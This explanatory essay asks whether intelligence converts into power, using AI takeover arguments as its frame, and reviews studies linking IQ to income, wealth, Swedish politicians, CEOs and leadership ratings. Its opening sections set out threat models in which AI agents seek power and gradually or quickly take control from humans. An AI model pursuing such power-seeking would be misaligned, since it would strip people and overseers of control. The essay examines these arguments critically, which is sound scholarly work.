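# Which human competences have converted into power, and what that suggests about AI

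## The claim that intelligence brings power, and the objection to it

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) worry that an advanced system could take control of the world from humans. Most versions of this worry rest on the claim that a mind far more intelligent than any human could get its way even if humans resisted. Power here means the ability to get one's way on a large scale, through resources, force or other people's obedience. Critics answer that the most intelligent humans seldom rule anything, so there is little reason to expect that a very intelligent machine would. Both sides appeal to history and psychology, but much of their disagreement is over what "intelligence" means.

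### The argument in premises

In its simplest form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans control other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI may come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin.
3. Therefore such an AI could take control from humans.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to popularize the argument, states its first premise in a passage that Thought Economics reproduces. He writes that humans do not have especially strong muscles or sharp teeth, and owe their position to their brains. He credits those brains with complex social organization as well as science and technology, so he means more by intelligence than academic ability.

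The classic source for the second premise is the mathematician I. J. Good, whom *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes. Good observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any human at every such activity could design a still better machine, and so on. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

The conclusion does not follow from these two premises alone. It also needs a third, roughly that a large enough gap in intelligence gives the more intelligent side control over the other. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public debates about AI risk, breaks speakers' reasoning into steps. Four speakers supplied the missing premise in the same way. They argued that AI will pass human-level intelligence, and that an entity that much more intelligent can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings. They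 concluded that humans cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does, and so face manipulation and catastrophe. Evidence about humans is relevant to the step about modelling and exploiting others, since some humans are much better at that than the rest.

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) ("x-risk" means existential risk) describes two ways an AI takeover might go. In the quick version, superhuman AI destroys humanity through schemes or technologies beyond human reach. In the gradual version, AI systems gather resources and influence because their intelligence makes both easier to get. The quick version needs a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to take control of the world against all opposition. No human has done that, so the human record is at best indirect evidence about the quick version. The record is more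 directly relevant to the gradual version, which looks much more like an ordinary career in business or politics.

Being able to take power is also separate from wanting it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the takeover argument, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, keeps the two apart. The argument is that by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. Building agents with the right goals will be much harder than building ones that merely look attractive to use. Some agents with the wrong goals will seek power over humans, and this power-seeking will grow until humans have lost all power, which will be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad disputes the claim that these agents will want power. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow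 even if he could get away with it. The claim that intelligence brings power concerns the later step, where attempts to take power succeed, and a person can doubt either step without doubting the other.

### Patel's objection

In May 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, published *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. The essay grew out of a conversation in which Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Intelligence could be defined more narrowly, as something like skill with abstract concepts, but Patel points out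 that "the physicists are not running the world," and that the most powerful people do not have the most of this skill.

Patel attributes power to authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to collaborate with whoever has them. He thinks games such as Diplomacy and Go have misled people's intuitions because they are designed to isolate and reward strategic reasoning.

He does think intelligence matters a great deal for groups. He cites the economist Garett Jones, on whose account a person's score on an intelligence test has only a modest relation to that person's income, while a nation's average score has a strong relation to how the nation fares. Patel's example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, in a country whose many Trevithicks helped it to build an empire. (Hence his forecast that automated firms will outcompete everyone,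 rather than a single AI outthinking everyone.)

Patel's objection is narrower than the slogan about physicists. He grants that AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he doubts that the present way of making AI smarter, by training it on economically valuable tasks such as coding, has much to do with power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a similar distinction a year earlier in "AI as Normal Technology". In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call intelligence a "slippery" concept and split it into capability and power. As the blogger dkalish describes their view in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, people who fear superintelligence assume that more capable systems will be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor do not assume this and look for safety in institutions, incentives and regulation.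 The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* argues that intelligence is only potential power, which people must turn into actual power, often painstakingly, in an unforgiving world.

The remark about physicists is weaker evidence than it sounds because there are so few physicists. Suppose one adult in 5,000 is a physicist and the world has about 200 heads of government. If physicists had the same chance as anyone else of becoming one, we would expect 0.04 physicists among the 200. If they were ten times as likely, we would still expect only 0.4, and about two times in three there would be none. Most physicists also never try for the job. (Angela Merkel, a physicist by training, did, and governed Germany for sixteen years.) To find out whether intelligence helps, one has to measure it and compare the chances of more and less intelligent people.

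### Test scores and the ability to achieve goals

Psychologists usually measure intelligence with a test and report the result as an intelligence quotient, or IQ. The average IQ is 100, and the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of distance from the average, is 15 points. About 16% of people lie more than one SD above the average, which for IQ means above 115, and about 2% lie more than two SDs above it, or above 130. "Tested intelligence" here means whatever these tests measure.

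Researchers usually express the link between tested intelligence and something else, such as income, as a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two things rise and fall together. At 1 they move in perfect step, and at 0 high values of one don't tend to go with either high or low values of the other. As an invented example, suppose tested intelligence and some measure of power had a correlation of 0.3. People with an IQ of 130, two SDs above average, would on average be 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 SDs above the mean in power. That is a real advantage, but if power followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of them would still have less power than the average person. The real case is messier, because power surely doesn't follow a bell curve.

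If "intelligence" means tested intelligence, then "intelligence brings power" is an empirical claim that could hold strongly, weakly or not at all. Patel guesses that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract reasoning than with height, though he gives no figure. Grace remarks that Mensa, a society for people with very high scores, is not a major force in the world. In everyday talk, people often use "intelligence" in nearly this sense. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, Fukuyama describes an old friend, an investor, who endlessly admires "very smart" people, by which he means people who are very good at math.

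Even a firm result about human test scores would be hard to apply to machines. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) points out, but nobody concludes from this that they match humans in general. The paper argues that the test puzzles at best correlate with some broader capacity in humans. A machine that does well on them may lack the other abilities that a person with the same score would probably have.

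AI researchers mostly mean something different by "intelligence". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed more than 70 definitions and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which Müller and Cannon quote alongside a similar definition from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* gives a variant by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It is part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is bringing about some outcome rather than others, as the chess program Stockfish steers a board toward checkmate. Good predictors come to similar predictions because there is one reality to check them against, but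 two equally skilled generals may steer toward opposite outcomes.

If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, the claim that it brings power is true almost by definition. A person with great power can achieve a great many goals, so Stalin would count as a genius. But this definition also makes the claim useless for prediction. It gives no reason to expect that a system which excels at mathematics or coding will gain power, because nobody could call the system highly intelligent in this sense until it had shown that it could achieve its goals in the world at large. If defenders of the argument instead mean the intelligence that tests measure, they need evidence that it leads to power.

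A definition of intelligence can avoid this circularity by excluding resources and luck. A passage in *The Futility of Intelligence*, a forum discussion, points out that the sentence "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" is informative because it rules out that Lee had overwhelming numbers, better technology or a run of luck. Power can be treated the same way, by asking what a person achieves with a given stock of soldiers, money and office. Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" has a similar effect, since success in one setting is not enough. Stalin got his way inside the Soviet Communist Party, but nobody knows how he would have done as a shopkeeper in Ohio. Under such a definition, Stalin's power no longer implies that he was a genius. But whether intelligence brings power is then an empirical question again, since resources and luck may matter more than anything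 a mind does with them.

Müller and Cannon say the takeover argument relies on a different double meaning of "intelligence". They say it uses the word for human-like general intelligence when claiming that AI would escape control, but only for skill at reaching given goals when claiming that AI could have any goals. They think a generally intelligent agent could reflect on its goals and revise them. Häggström (2021) defends the argument against them but agrees that their version of it captures an important aspect of how many researchers think. This dispute is about what goals an AI would have, so resolving it would not settle whether intelligence brings power.

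### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

Yudkowsky and Soares take up the objection about nerds in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, another page of their supplement. They accept that many of the most successful humans are charismatic politicians, chief executives and pop stars, and that nerds do not run the world, but they deny that this counts against their claim. By "intelligence" they mean what separates humans from mice, and they treat the difference between nerds and jocks as a detail within it. Charisma, they write, "isn't a substance produced by your kidneys", and like engineering skill it comes from processes in the brain, some of them unconscious. An artificial intelligence in their sense would have everything that sets human brains apart, including whatever lets an orator move a crowd to tears.

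This reply works as an account of what "intelligence" means. If intelligence includes social skill (reading, persuading, recruiting and managing people), then neither a powerful person with a middling test score nor a powerless physicist is a counterexample. The physicist may have a lot of one ability and little of another. The reply also partly avoids the circularity, since anyone can list abilities that humans have and mice lack without first checking who holds power.

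It does not follow that AI will have all of those abilities, even though humans have them together in uneven amounts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to have what they call strange intelligence, superhuman in some domains and below human level in others, with occasional errors that few people would make. They add that such errors do not by themselves show a lack of general ability, so failing at an easy task does not show that a system is harmless. One reader of Patel's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that an AI could in principle combine a great physicist's abstract understanding with Trump's intuitive grasp of people. That is possible in principle, but systems need to be tested to find out whether they actually acquire the social ability.

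It is also unclear that the whole set of abilities would be enough for power, since nearly all humans have it and yet have little power. The abilities that distinguish humans from mice don't explain why a president has more power than a bus driver. Yudkowsky and Soares can respond that a superhuman AI would have far more of each ability than any president, but that is a further claim, which the point about charisma and kidneys doesn't support.

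Grace names some of the other things that help: money, social standing, allies, evident trustworthiness, not facing discrimination. An AI might start with little of any of these. She also pulls apart two ideas that people easily run together. It may be that whoever has more control today tends to have a still larger share tomorrow. It is a different thing to say that whoever has more *intelligence* today will have the larger share tomorrow, even against a rival who starts with more of everything else. An AI that began with no money, office or friends would need the idea about intelligence to be true, and Grace says she does not know why one would expect it. (She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, just not an overwhelmingly likely outcome.)

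### Selection on the outcome

The lives of people who gained power are an obvious place to look for evidence of how much intelligence matters compared with other advantages. They are easy to misread, because history books mostly cover people who won. Studying only those who succeeded, known as selection on the outcome, hides how many people with the same traits failed.

Biographies of people who won power can't show by themselves whether ruthlessness helped, because that also depends on how many of the people who tried were ruthless. Suppose that 1,000 people try to seize power in some country over a century and ten succeed. Eight of the ten are ruthless, meaning ready to harm, deceive or discard others to get ahead. If 800 of the 1,000 contenders were ruthless, then eight of those 800 succeeded and so did two of the other 200. That is 1% of each group, so ruthlessness made no difference.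 If only 200 of the contenders were ruthless, then 4% of them succeeded, compared with 0.25% of the others, a sixteenfold advantage.

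## How well intelligence tests predict income, wealth and status

Unlike biographies, long-term studies that begin with a test in childhood or adolescence include the people who failed, because the researchers tested everyone before anyone knew who would succeed. Most of these studies measure schooling, jobs and money rather than power itself. These are rough stand-ins, although money is one form of power and a senior job often brings another.

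### Education, occupation and income

Tarmo Strenze's *Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (2015) reprints his 2007 meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) of how well intelligence test scores predict later success. It draws on 49 datasets, 36 of them American. His best estimates use only samples in which people took the test before age 19 and were over 29 when researchers measured their success. The table compares these estimates with his figures for two other predictors, parents' social status and school grades. All the figures are corrected for measurement error, so the raw correlations are somewhat lower.

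| Correlation with later | Education | Occupation | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested intelligence | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Parents' social status | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| School grades | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Tested intelligence comes out ahead in every column, but its lead over parents' status is small, and Strenze does not consider it significant. Income is hard to predict. Even level of education, the strongest predictor of income in the thesis, has a correlation of only 0.29 with it. The correlation between intelligence and income rises with age. It is about zero among people aged 20 to 24, presumably because many future high earners are still studying or have just started work, and reaches about 0.3 by the late thirties.

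Strenze found no consistent change in these correlations over the twentieth century. A later study of Norwegian men born between 1950 and 1991, *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts*, found a weaker correlation with education among those born later. The figure for education may therefore already be too high for younger people, at least in Norway.

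The thesis also collects other researchers' meta-analyses, a few of which cover outcomes closer to power than income is. Intelligence has a correlation of 0.28 with promotions at work, 0.25 with becoming the leader of a group, 0.10 with popularity in a group, and 0.07 with success in negotiation. The negotiation figure rests on only 862 people, but it is lower than one would expect if a more intelligent party could read and exploit a less intelligent one. Intelligence tests seem to measure little of what makes a good negotiator.

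### What a correlation of 0.23 means for one person

Suppose you pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher test score also has the higher income. With a correlation of 0.23, you would win about 57% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. If you bet instead that the higher scorer has more years of education, where the correlation is 0.56, you would win about 69% of the time. (These figures assume that both traits follow a bell curve, which is reasonable for incomes only after converting them to ranks.) Differences in test scores account for about 5% of the variation in income, so a score is close to useless for guessing how much one particular person will earn.

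The same weak correlation makes a bigger proportional difference to the chance of rare outcomes. Under the same assumptions, a person with an IQ of 130 has only a 2.8% chance of reaching the top 1% of incomes, but that is more than three times the 0.8% chance of a person with an IQ of 100.

### Wealth

Income is what a person earns in a year, and wealth is what they have accumulated. There is less evidence on wealth, and it gives less support to intelligence as a predictor. Jay Zagorsky (2007), in *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, used a survey that has followed a large group of Americans since their youth. According to a Macmillan textbook caption, the raw correlation between their test scores and later income was 0.30 across 7,403 people. With other factors held constant, each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, or roughly $3,500 to $9,200 per standard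 deviation (15 points).

Zagorsky found almost no link between intelligence test scores and wealth. Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) reports that people with below-average scores were about as wealthy as higher scorers in similar circumstances, and that a number of very intelligent people had got into financial trouble. But if intelligence makes people wealthier mainly by getting them better-paid jobs, comparing people with the same pay removes most of the effect. The result is therefore good evidence that clever people are no better at holding on to a given income, but much weaker evidence that intelligence has nothing to do with getting rich.

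### Children who scored in the top 1%

A correlation across the whole population could hide a ceiling above which more intelligence makes no difference. The best evidence on this comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow run. Its participants took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, at about age 12, and the researchers have followed them for decades.

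Lubinski (2025), in *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, compares two groups of these children. One group scored about as well as the average college-bound student in the last year of high school and later earned doctorates at ten times the usual rate. The other group matched the top 5% of those older students. They earned doctorates at twenty times the usual rate, and also had more patents, publications and income, and more prestigious occupations. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) describes a similar pattern in mathematical ability at 13. Children who scored at the level of one in 10,000 later did much better than those who only just made the top 1%, on measures such as doctorates, patents and tenure at research universities.

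Getting into better universities does not seem to fully explain why the cleverest children achieved more later. Lubinski reports that creative achievements such as patents still become more likely with higher ability when researchers compare people with the same degree from universities of similar prestige. He concludes that there is no threshold above which more ability stops helping, which seems right for science and invention. But most of the outcomes in these studies are intellectual, and people earn doctorates largely by doing well on more tests. The follow-ups give little idea of how many of these children went on to hold authority over other people.

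### Do the highest earners have the highest scores?

Sweden used to test the cognitive ability of nearly all its young men for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) links these scores to later pay for about 59,000 men. Average ability rose steeply with pay through the middle of the range. Above about €60,000 a year it levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Those top earners were paid twice as much as the men in the next 2 to 3%, according to Linköping University (2023), Keuschnigg's employer. The researchers had predicted a plateau on the theory that family advantages and early luck matter more than ability near the top.

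Within weeks, the economist Marko Terviö had applied the same analysis to Finnish conscripts. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) found curves very similar to the Swedish ones for the bottom 90% of earners. In the top 10%, unlike in Sweden, ability kept rising with pay, and at an increasing rate. Of the men in the top 1% of earners, 29% scored in the highest of the test's nine bands, which is designed to hold about 4% of people.

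| | Sweden: Keuschnigg and colleagues | Finland: Terviö |
|---|---|---|
| Men with 11 years of earnings | 59,387 | about 336,000 |
| Which men | Entered the labour market 1991–2003 | Born 1962–74 |
| Ages at which earnings count | Centred on 40 | 35–45 |
| Test | Four parts, before service | Three parts, early in service |
| Earnings | Wages | Wages and business income |
| Ability in the top tenth of earners | Flat, with a slight dip at the end | Rises ever more steeply |

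Chance can't explain the gap. The Swedish top 1% is about 590 men, so their average score has a standard error of only about 0.04 SD. That might be enough to produce the slight dip, but it is too small to conceal a steep rise. The Finnish pay records don't seem to explain the gap either. Statistics Finland had replaced the highest wages with a single typical figure for the top 1%, which would tend to flatten Terviö's curve near the top. Leaving out business income also made little difference to his results.

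Terviö offers some tentative guesses about why the two countries differ. Some high earners can take their pay as capital income, which neither study counts, and the two countries may draw the line between pay and capital income differently. Or perhaps future top earners in Sweden didn't try very hard on the test. Swedes took it before service began, so the data include men who never served. He says he cannot think of an economic mechanism that would work in only one of the countries. *IQ & Income*, a post on the blog Persistent Ruminator, suggests that the Swedes were earlier in their careers, but the main Swedish result covers the same ages as the Finnish one.

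Pay in finance is another candidate. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) found that pay in Swedish finance surged without any improvement in the measured talent of its workers. This could help to flatten the curve, but only if Finnish finance was different.

The Swedish sample itself looks to me a more likely culprit than any of these.

Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of great intelligence?* (2023) quotes a methods section in which the sample shrinks from 670,203 men who entered the labour market in those years to 59,387, fewer than one in ten. Terviö started from whole birth cohorts and kept well over half of their members. It is an open question whether the Swedish selection creates the plateau.

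Terviö then joined Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg to study Norway as well as Finland, with over 350,000 men from each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces their abstract. In Norway, as in Finland, the link between ability and earnings is steepest at the top, and men with the lowest scores are almost absent from the top 1%. The plateau appeared in a much smaller sample, 59,000 men from Sweden alone, so it looks more like something peculiar to the Swedish data than a general rule.

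The studies also disagree less than they seem to. The top 1% of earners score on average one SD above the median earner in Finland and Norway, and about one SD above the mean in Sweden, so in all three countries the typical member of the top 1% has an IQ somewhere around 115. The studies differ on how much lower well-paid people below the top 1% score. None of them looks separately at the few people with enormous fortunes, for whom luck may play a different part.

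### How able are high earners, and how much do able people earn?

The plateau, if it exists, is in the ability of people who already have high pay, and it does not show that extra ability stops raising earnings. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review, describes a study by Lindqvist and colleagues that grouped Swedish conscripts by test score and compared their earnings. Earnings rose most steeply with score among the lowest scorers, and at a similar rate in all the other groups. So in Sweden, abler men may earn more all the way up the range of scores, even though the best-paid men are no abler than the fairly well-paid. Both can be true because moderately able men are so numerous that the lucky ones among them can fill many of the best-paid jobs.

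The two questions have different answers in the Finnish data as well. Men from the highest test band, which contains 4% of men, make up 29% of the top 1% of earners. But the 1% of men with the highest scores earned wages in the country's top 1% in only 11% of the years between ages 35 and 45. Some of this difference is arithmetic. Even if every top earner came from the highest test band, three quarters of the men in that band would still fall outside the top 1%, because the band has four times as many men as there are places.

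The claim that intelligence brings power depends more on how much able people gain than on who is at the top, which is the subject of Patel's remark about physicists.

### Family background and schooling

Children of well-off parents tend to score higher on tests and also to get better jobs, so family background could explain some of the link between scores and success. Strenze argues that it cannot explain the whole link, because parents' status would then predict success better than test scores do, and it doesn't. This argument is suggestive at best, because parents' education, occupation and income are a crude measure of what a family gives a child, and a crude measure correlates more weakly with success.

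A better check is to compare people from similar families. Strenze reports that in most such studies, intelligence still predicts success after allowing for parents' education, occupation and income, the number of siblings and the absence of a parent. Family background also usually predicts success after allowing for intelligence. He cites an earlier meta-analysis by Bowles, Gintis and Osborne, in which one extra SD of intelligence went with 0.15 SD more income when several other predictors were held constant. Strenze's own figure is 0.23, so those other predictors would account for about a third of the link, but the comparison is rough because the two analyses drew on different studies.

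Sibling comparisons control better for family background, since siblings share parents, a home and usually a neighbourhood. If the higher-scoring sibling tends to do better, the family's money or connections are unlikely to be the reason. *More than general intelligence* cites three such studies, from 1995, 2002 and 2019, as evidence that intelligence has a causal effect on social and economic status. Siblings still differ in health, personality and how their parents treat them, so these comparisons cannot rule out every other explanation.

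Schooling, unlike family background, is partly a result of ability. In *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle*, Falch and Sandgren (2008) linked tests that Swedish children took at age ten, before they had made any choices about education, to their earnings from age 20 to 65. Most of the financial return to early ability came through education, because clever children stayed in school longer and the extra schooling raised their earnings.

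This leaves open why schooling helps people get ahead. Strenze describes one possible reason that has little to do with solving problems, which is that colleges and employers use tests to decide whom to admit or hire, so a high score itself helps someone get in. American colleges, for instance, have relied heavily on entrance exams whose results correlate strongly with IQ. He found only one published study that tried to measure how much this contributes. To the extent that it does, high scorers get ahead because other people have agreed to reward high scores, and an equally clever person who had never been tested would gain less.

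## Abilities and character of politicians and chief executives

Researchers have matched Swedish men's conscription scores with the public offices and company posts they held decades later. These positions are more direct measures of power than pay or degrees. The records also include men who sought such positions unsuccessfully or never sought them.

### Swedish politicians

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers everyone who ran for a municipal council or the national parliament in Sweden between 1982 and 2010. Of these more than 200,000 people, about 50,000 won a seat. For men born from 1951 to 1980, the paper also uses two military scores, each from 1 to 9. The cognitive score comes from a written test and is much like an IQ score. The leadership score comes from an interview in which a psychologist judges social maturity, energy, initiative and emotional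 stability. The two scores are not fully independent, because the psychologist sees the cognitive score beforehand and gives no leadership score to men who scored below 5.

The average Swedish man had a cognitive score of 5.1. Men who ran for a council and lost averaged 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Mayors were thus 0.68 SD (roughly 10 IQ points) above the average man, and members of parliament about 0.84 SD (roughly 13 points). Leadership scores rose in the same order and by similar amounts. Mayors are powerful in Sweden, where municipalities run schools and elderly care and spend about a quarter of GDP.

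Councillors also outscored their own siblings. Their lead on the cognitive test was about 5 IQ points, or 70% of their lead over the general population. Family background can't explain that part of the lead. It also doesn't seem to matter much for local office, since the fathers of councillors and mayors had about average incomes. The fathers of members of parliament earned somewhat more.

Economists had reason to expect the opposite result, because able people give up more when they go into politics. Dal Bó and colleagues put this in a small model. Suppose a young person earns *y* in a private job and can expect to earn *γy* later in life. Local politics takes time away from that career and costs a fraction *δ* of the later earnings. It also brings a chance *π* of becoming mayor, which pays *w* but means leaving the private job. If *p* is what the person would pay for the satisfaction of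 political work, then entering politics is worthwhile when

*p* + *πw* ≥ [*δ* + *π*(1 − *δ*)] *γy*

The right-hand side grows with ability, because *y* does, while the left-hand side stays the same. So among equally enthusiastic people, the most able stay out. If parties picked at random from the volunteers, politicians would be less able than the average citizen. In fact they are more able, which in the model means that parties must prefer able candidates. But the model assumes that enthusiasm for politics is unrelated to ability. If more able people care more about policy, party selection may explain less of the difference.

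The party lists give more direct evidence. In local parties that always supplied the mayor, the politicians at the top of the ballot outscored the party's elected politicians as a whole by one point on the cognitive test, or about half a standard deviation. In local parties that never supplied the mayor, the difference was about a tenth of a point. Either parties are choosier about the top spot when it leads to power, or able people compete harder for it.

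### Chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), used the same conscription tests to study chief executives. Their data cover 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom held that job at some point between 2004 and 2010. They looked at the cognitive score, a "non-cognitive" score from the psychologist's interview, and height.

The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of men on cognitive ability and 92% on non-cognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. His cognitive score corresponds to an IQ of about 114, close to the average for the top 1% of earners. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive. Non-cognitive ability got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. With these weights, an extra centimetre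 of height counts about as much as 0.9 IQ points. The median large-company chief executive was in the top 5% of men on the combined measure.

Being in the top 5% for these traits is far from enough to become chief executive of a large company. More than 60,000 men in the data had a better combination of traits than the typical man in that job. Many worked in other fields, such as medicine or engineering, but about 18,000 were in management, more than 100 for every man who ran a large company. The three traits also explain only about a tenth of the extra pay that these chief executives receive. Founders and heirs who run their own family's company can bypass the usual competition for the job, and they score about half an SD lower in cognitive ability than chief executives of companies that no family controls.

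The same data can show how much a high cognitive score improves a man's chances of running a large company. The last column of this table is each group's share of large-company chief executives divided by its share of all men.

| Cognitive score | Share of men | Share of large-company chief executives | Chance compared with the average man |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 75% | 31% | 0.4 times |
| 7 | 13% | 31% | 2.4 times |
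| 8 | 8% | 21% | 2.6 times |
| 9 | 4% | 17% | 4.3 times |

A man in the top band was about ten times as likely to run a large company as a man in the bottom three quarters, though his chance was still only about one in 2,000. There were only about 150 such chief executives, so the small difference between bands 7 and 8 is not meaningful, and luck could account for some of the jump to band 9. But there is no sign that higher scores stop helping beyond some point.

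### Are leaders chosen for their intellect?

Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with other elite occupations. The comparison uses figures for 2011 alone, when politicians scored slightly lower than across all the elections in the study.

| Men in Sweden, 2011 | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
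| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), use this table to argue that an AI's intellect would not make it a ruler. They think the main advantage of AI over humans will be in processing large amounts of information quickly, and that IQ roughly measures this skill in people. If it were the key to leading companies or countries, they write, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three SDs above the mean. Swedish leaders are less than one SD above it, and score lower than doctors and economists who earn less. (Barak and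 Edelman put this down to the limits of long-term planning in an unpredictable world.)

In the Swedish data, intelligence scores rise at each step from losing candidate to member of parliament, and from the head of a small company to the head of a large one. This suggests that intelligence is one of several skills these jobs require, and that having more of it still helps. Swedish leaders are not the cleverest people in Sweden, but they would all come from the top 0.1% only if intelligence were almost the only thing that mattered, which hardly anyone believes.

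The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence than it seems. Doctors scored more than a point higher than mayors on the cognitive test and the same on leadership, and the data included nearly 30,000 doctors but only 247 mayors. If those two scores decided who governs, doctors could have held every mayor's office in the country. Presumably most of them never wanted to. Medical schools also choose students largely by grades and test results, which partly explains doctors' high average score. The table doesn't show how doctors would do if they went into politics. Academics face a more obvious obstacle, since their leadership scores were about the same as an ordinary councillor's.

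A commenter on the essay's Alignment Forum copy suggests that when jobs need several skills, the incentive to select for intelligence is strongest in the jobs where a little more of it makes the most difference. This would explain why doctors score higher than mayors even if intelligence helps both. Barak and Edelman could accept most of this argument, since it implies that extra intelligence may be worth less in a leader than in a doctor.

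Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, argues there that IQ stops being a useful measure somewhat above the average, because beyond that point people are gifted in different ways, such as business sense, charisma or military genius. Barak replies that successful leaders owe much to the match between their talents and their situation. Steve Jobs made Apple the largest company in the world but had failed with NeXT, and Abraham Lincoln might not have handled the Cold War as well as he handled the Civil War. Kosoy answers that you could say the same of a brilliant mathematician who proves one theorem and makes no headway on another.

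Adams and colleagues cite earlier research that followed chief executives from one firm to another and found that who is in charge affects how a company is run. But cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height explain very little of that effect. So either business talent consists mostly of things the Swedish army didn't measure, as Kosoy would expect, or much of what looks like talent is fit and circumstance.

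### Intelligence and how well people lead

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. Intelligence tends to vary less in these samples than in the population, and correcting for this raises the correlation to 0.27. The correlation was higher in studies that used other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence than in those that used a written test. People probably assume that those who look like leaders are also intelligent.

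The figures give only limited support to the headline of the University of Florida's press release about this research, *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004). DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) point out that in Judge's own meta-analyses, personality traits correlated with effective leadership at 0.16 to 0.24, about the same as intelligence at 0.21. Several personality traits together may well predict more than intelligence does, but the earlier studies had not tested the two against each other, so nobody could tell how far their effects overlapped.

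A leader might also be too clever for the people being led. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested a theory that Simonton had published in 1985. In the version most relevant here, a leader can win over less intelligent people only if they are within one SD of the leader, because the rest can't follow what the leader says. Anyone more intelligent than the leader is likely to criticize. The leader's influence is the share of the group that can be won over minus the share likely to criticize.

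If intelligence follows a bell curve, a leader of exactly average intelligence can win over 34% of the group and faces criticism from 50%, for a score of −16. At two SDs above the group's average, only 2% are critics, but only 14% are close enough to be won over, so the score is about 11. Influence peaks in between, where 2*φ*(*z*) = *φ*(*z* − 1). Here *z* is the leader's distance above the group's average in SDs, and *φ* is the height of the bell curve. At the solution, *z* = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.2, the leader wins over 31% and faces criticism from 12%, for a score of 19.

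Antonakis and colleagues gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers, nearly all from seven multinational companies, and asked subordinates, peers and bosses to rate how they led. They estimated that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106, so the theory predicted that ratings would peak for managers with an IQ of about 124. Ratings peaked at about 120. Few people have IQs much higher than that, so the evidence for a decline above the peak probably comes from a small number of managers. The ratings also measure how good a leader seems, which may not match the results the leader gets.

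The theory also assumes that very intelligent leaders can't simply speak more plainly, because they would sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues note that if leaders could simplify their message and keep everyone's respect, the problem of comprehension would disappear, and more intelligence would always help or at least do no harm. A leader who could speak to each follower separately would be much more likely to manage this than one who has to address a crowd.

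### American presidents

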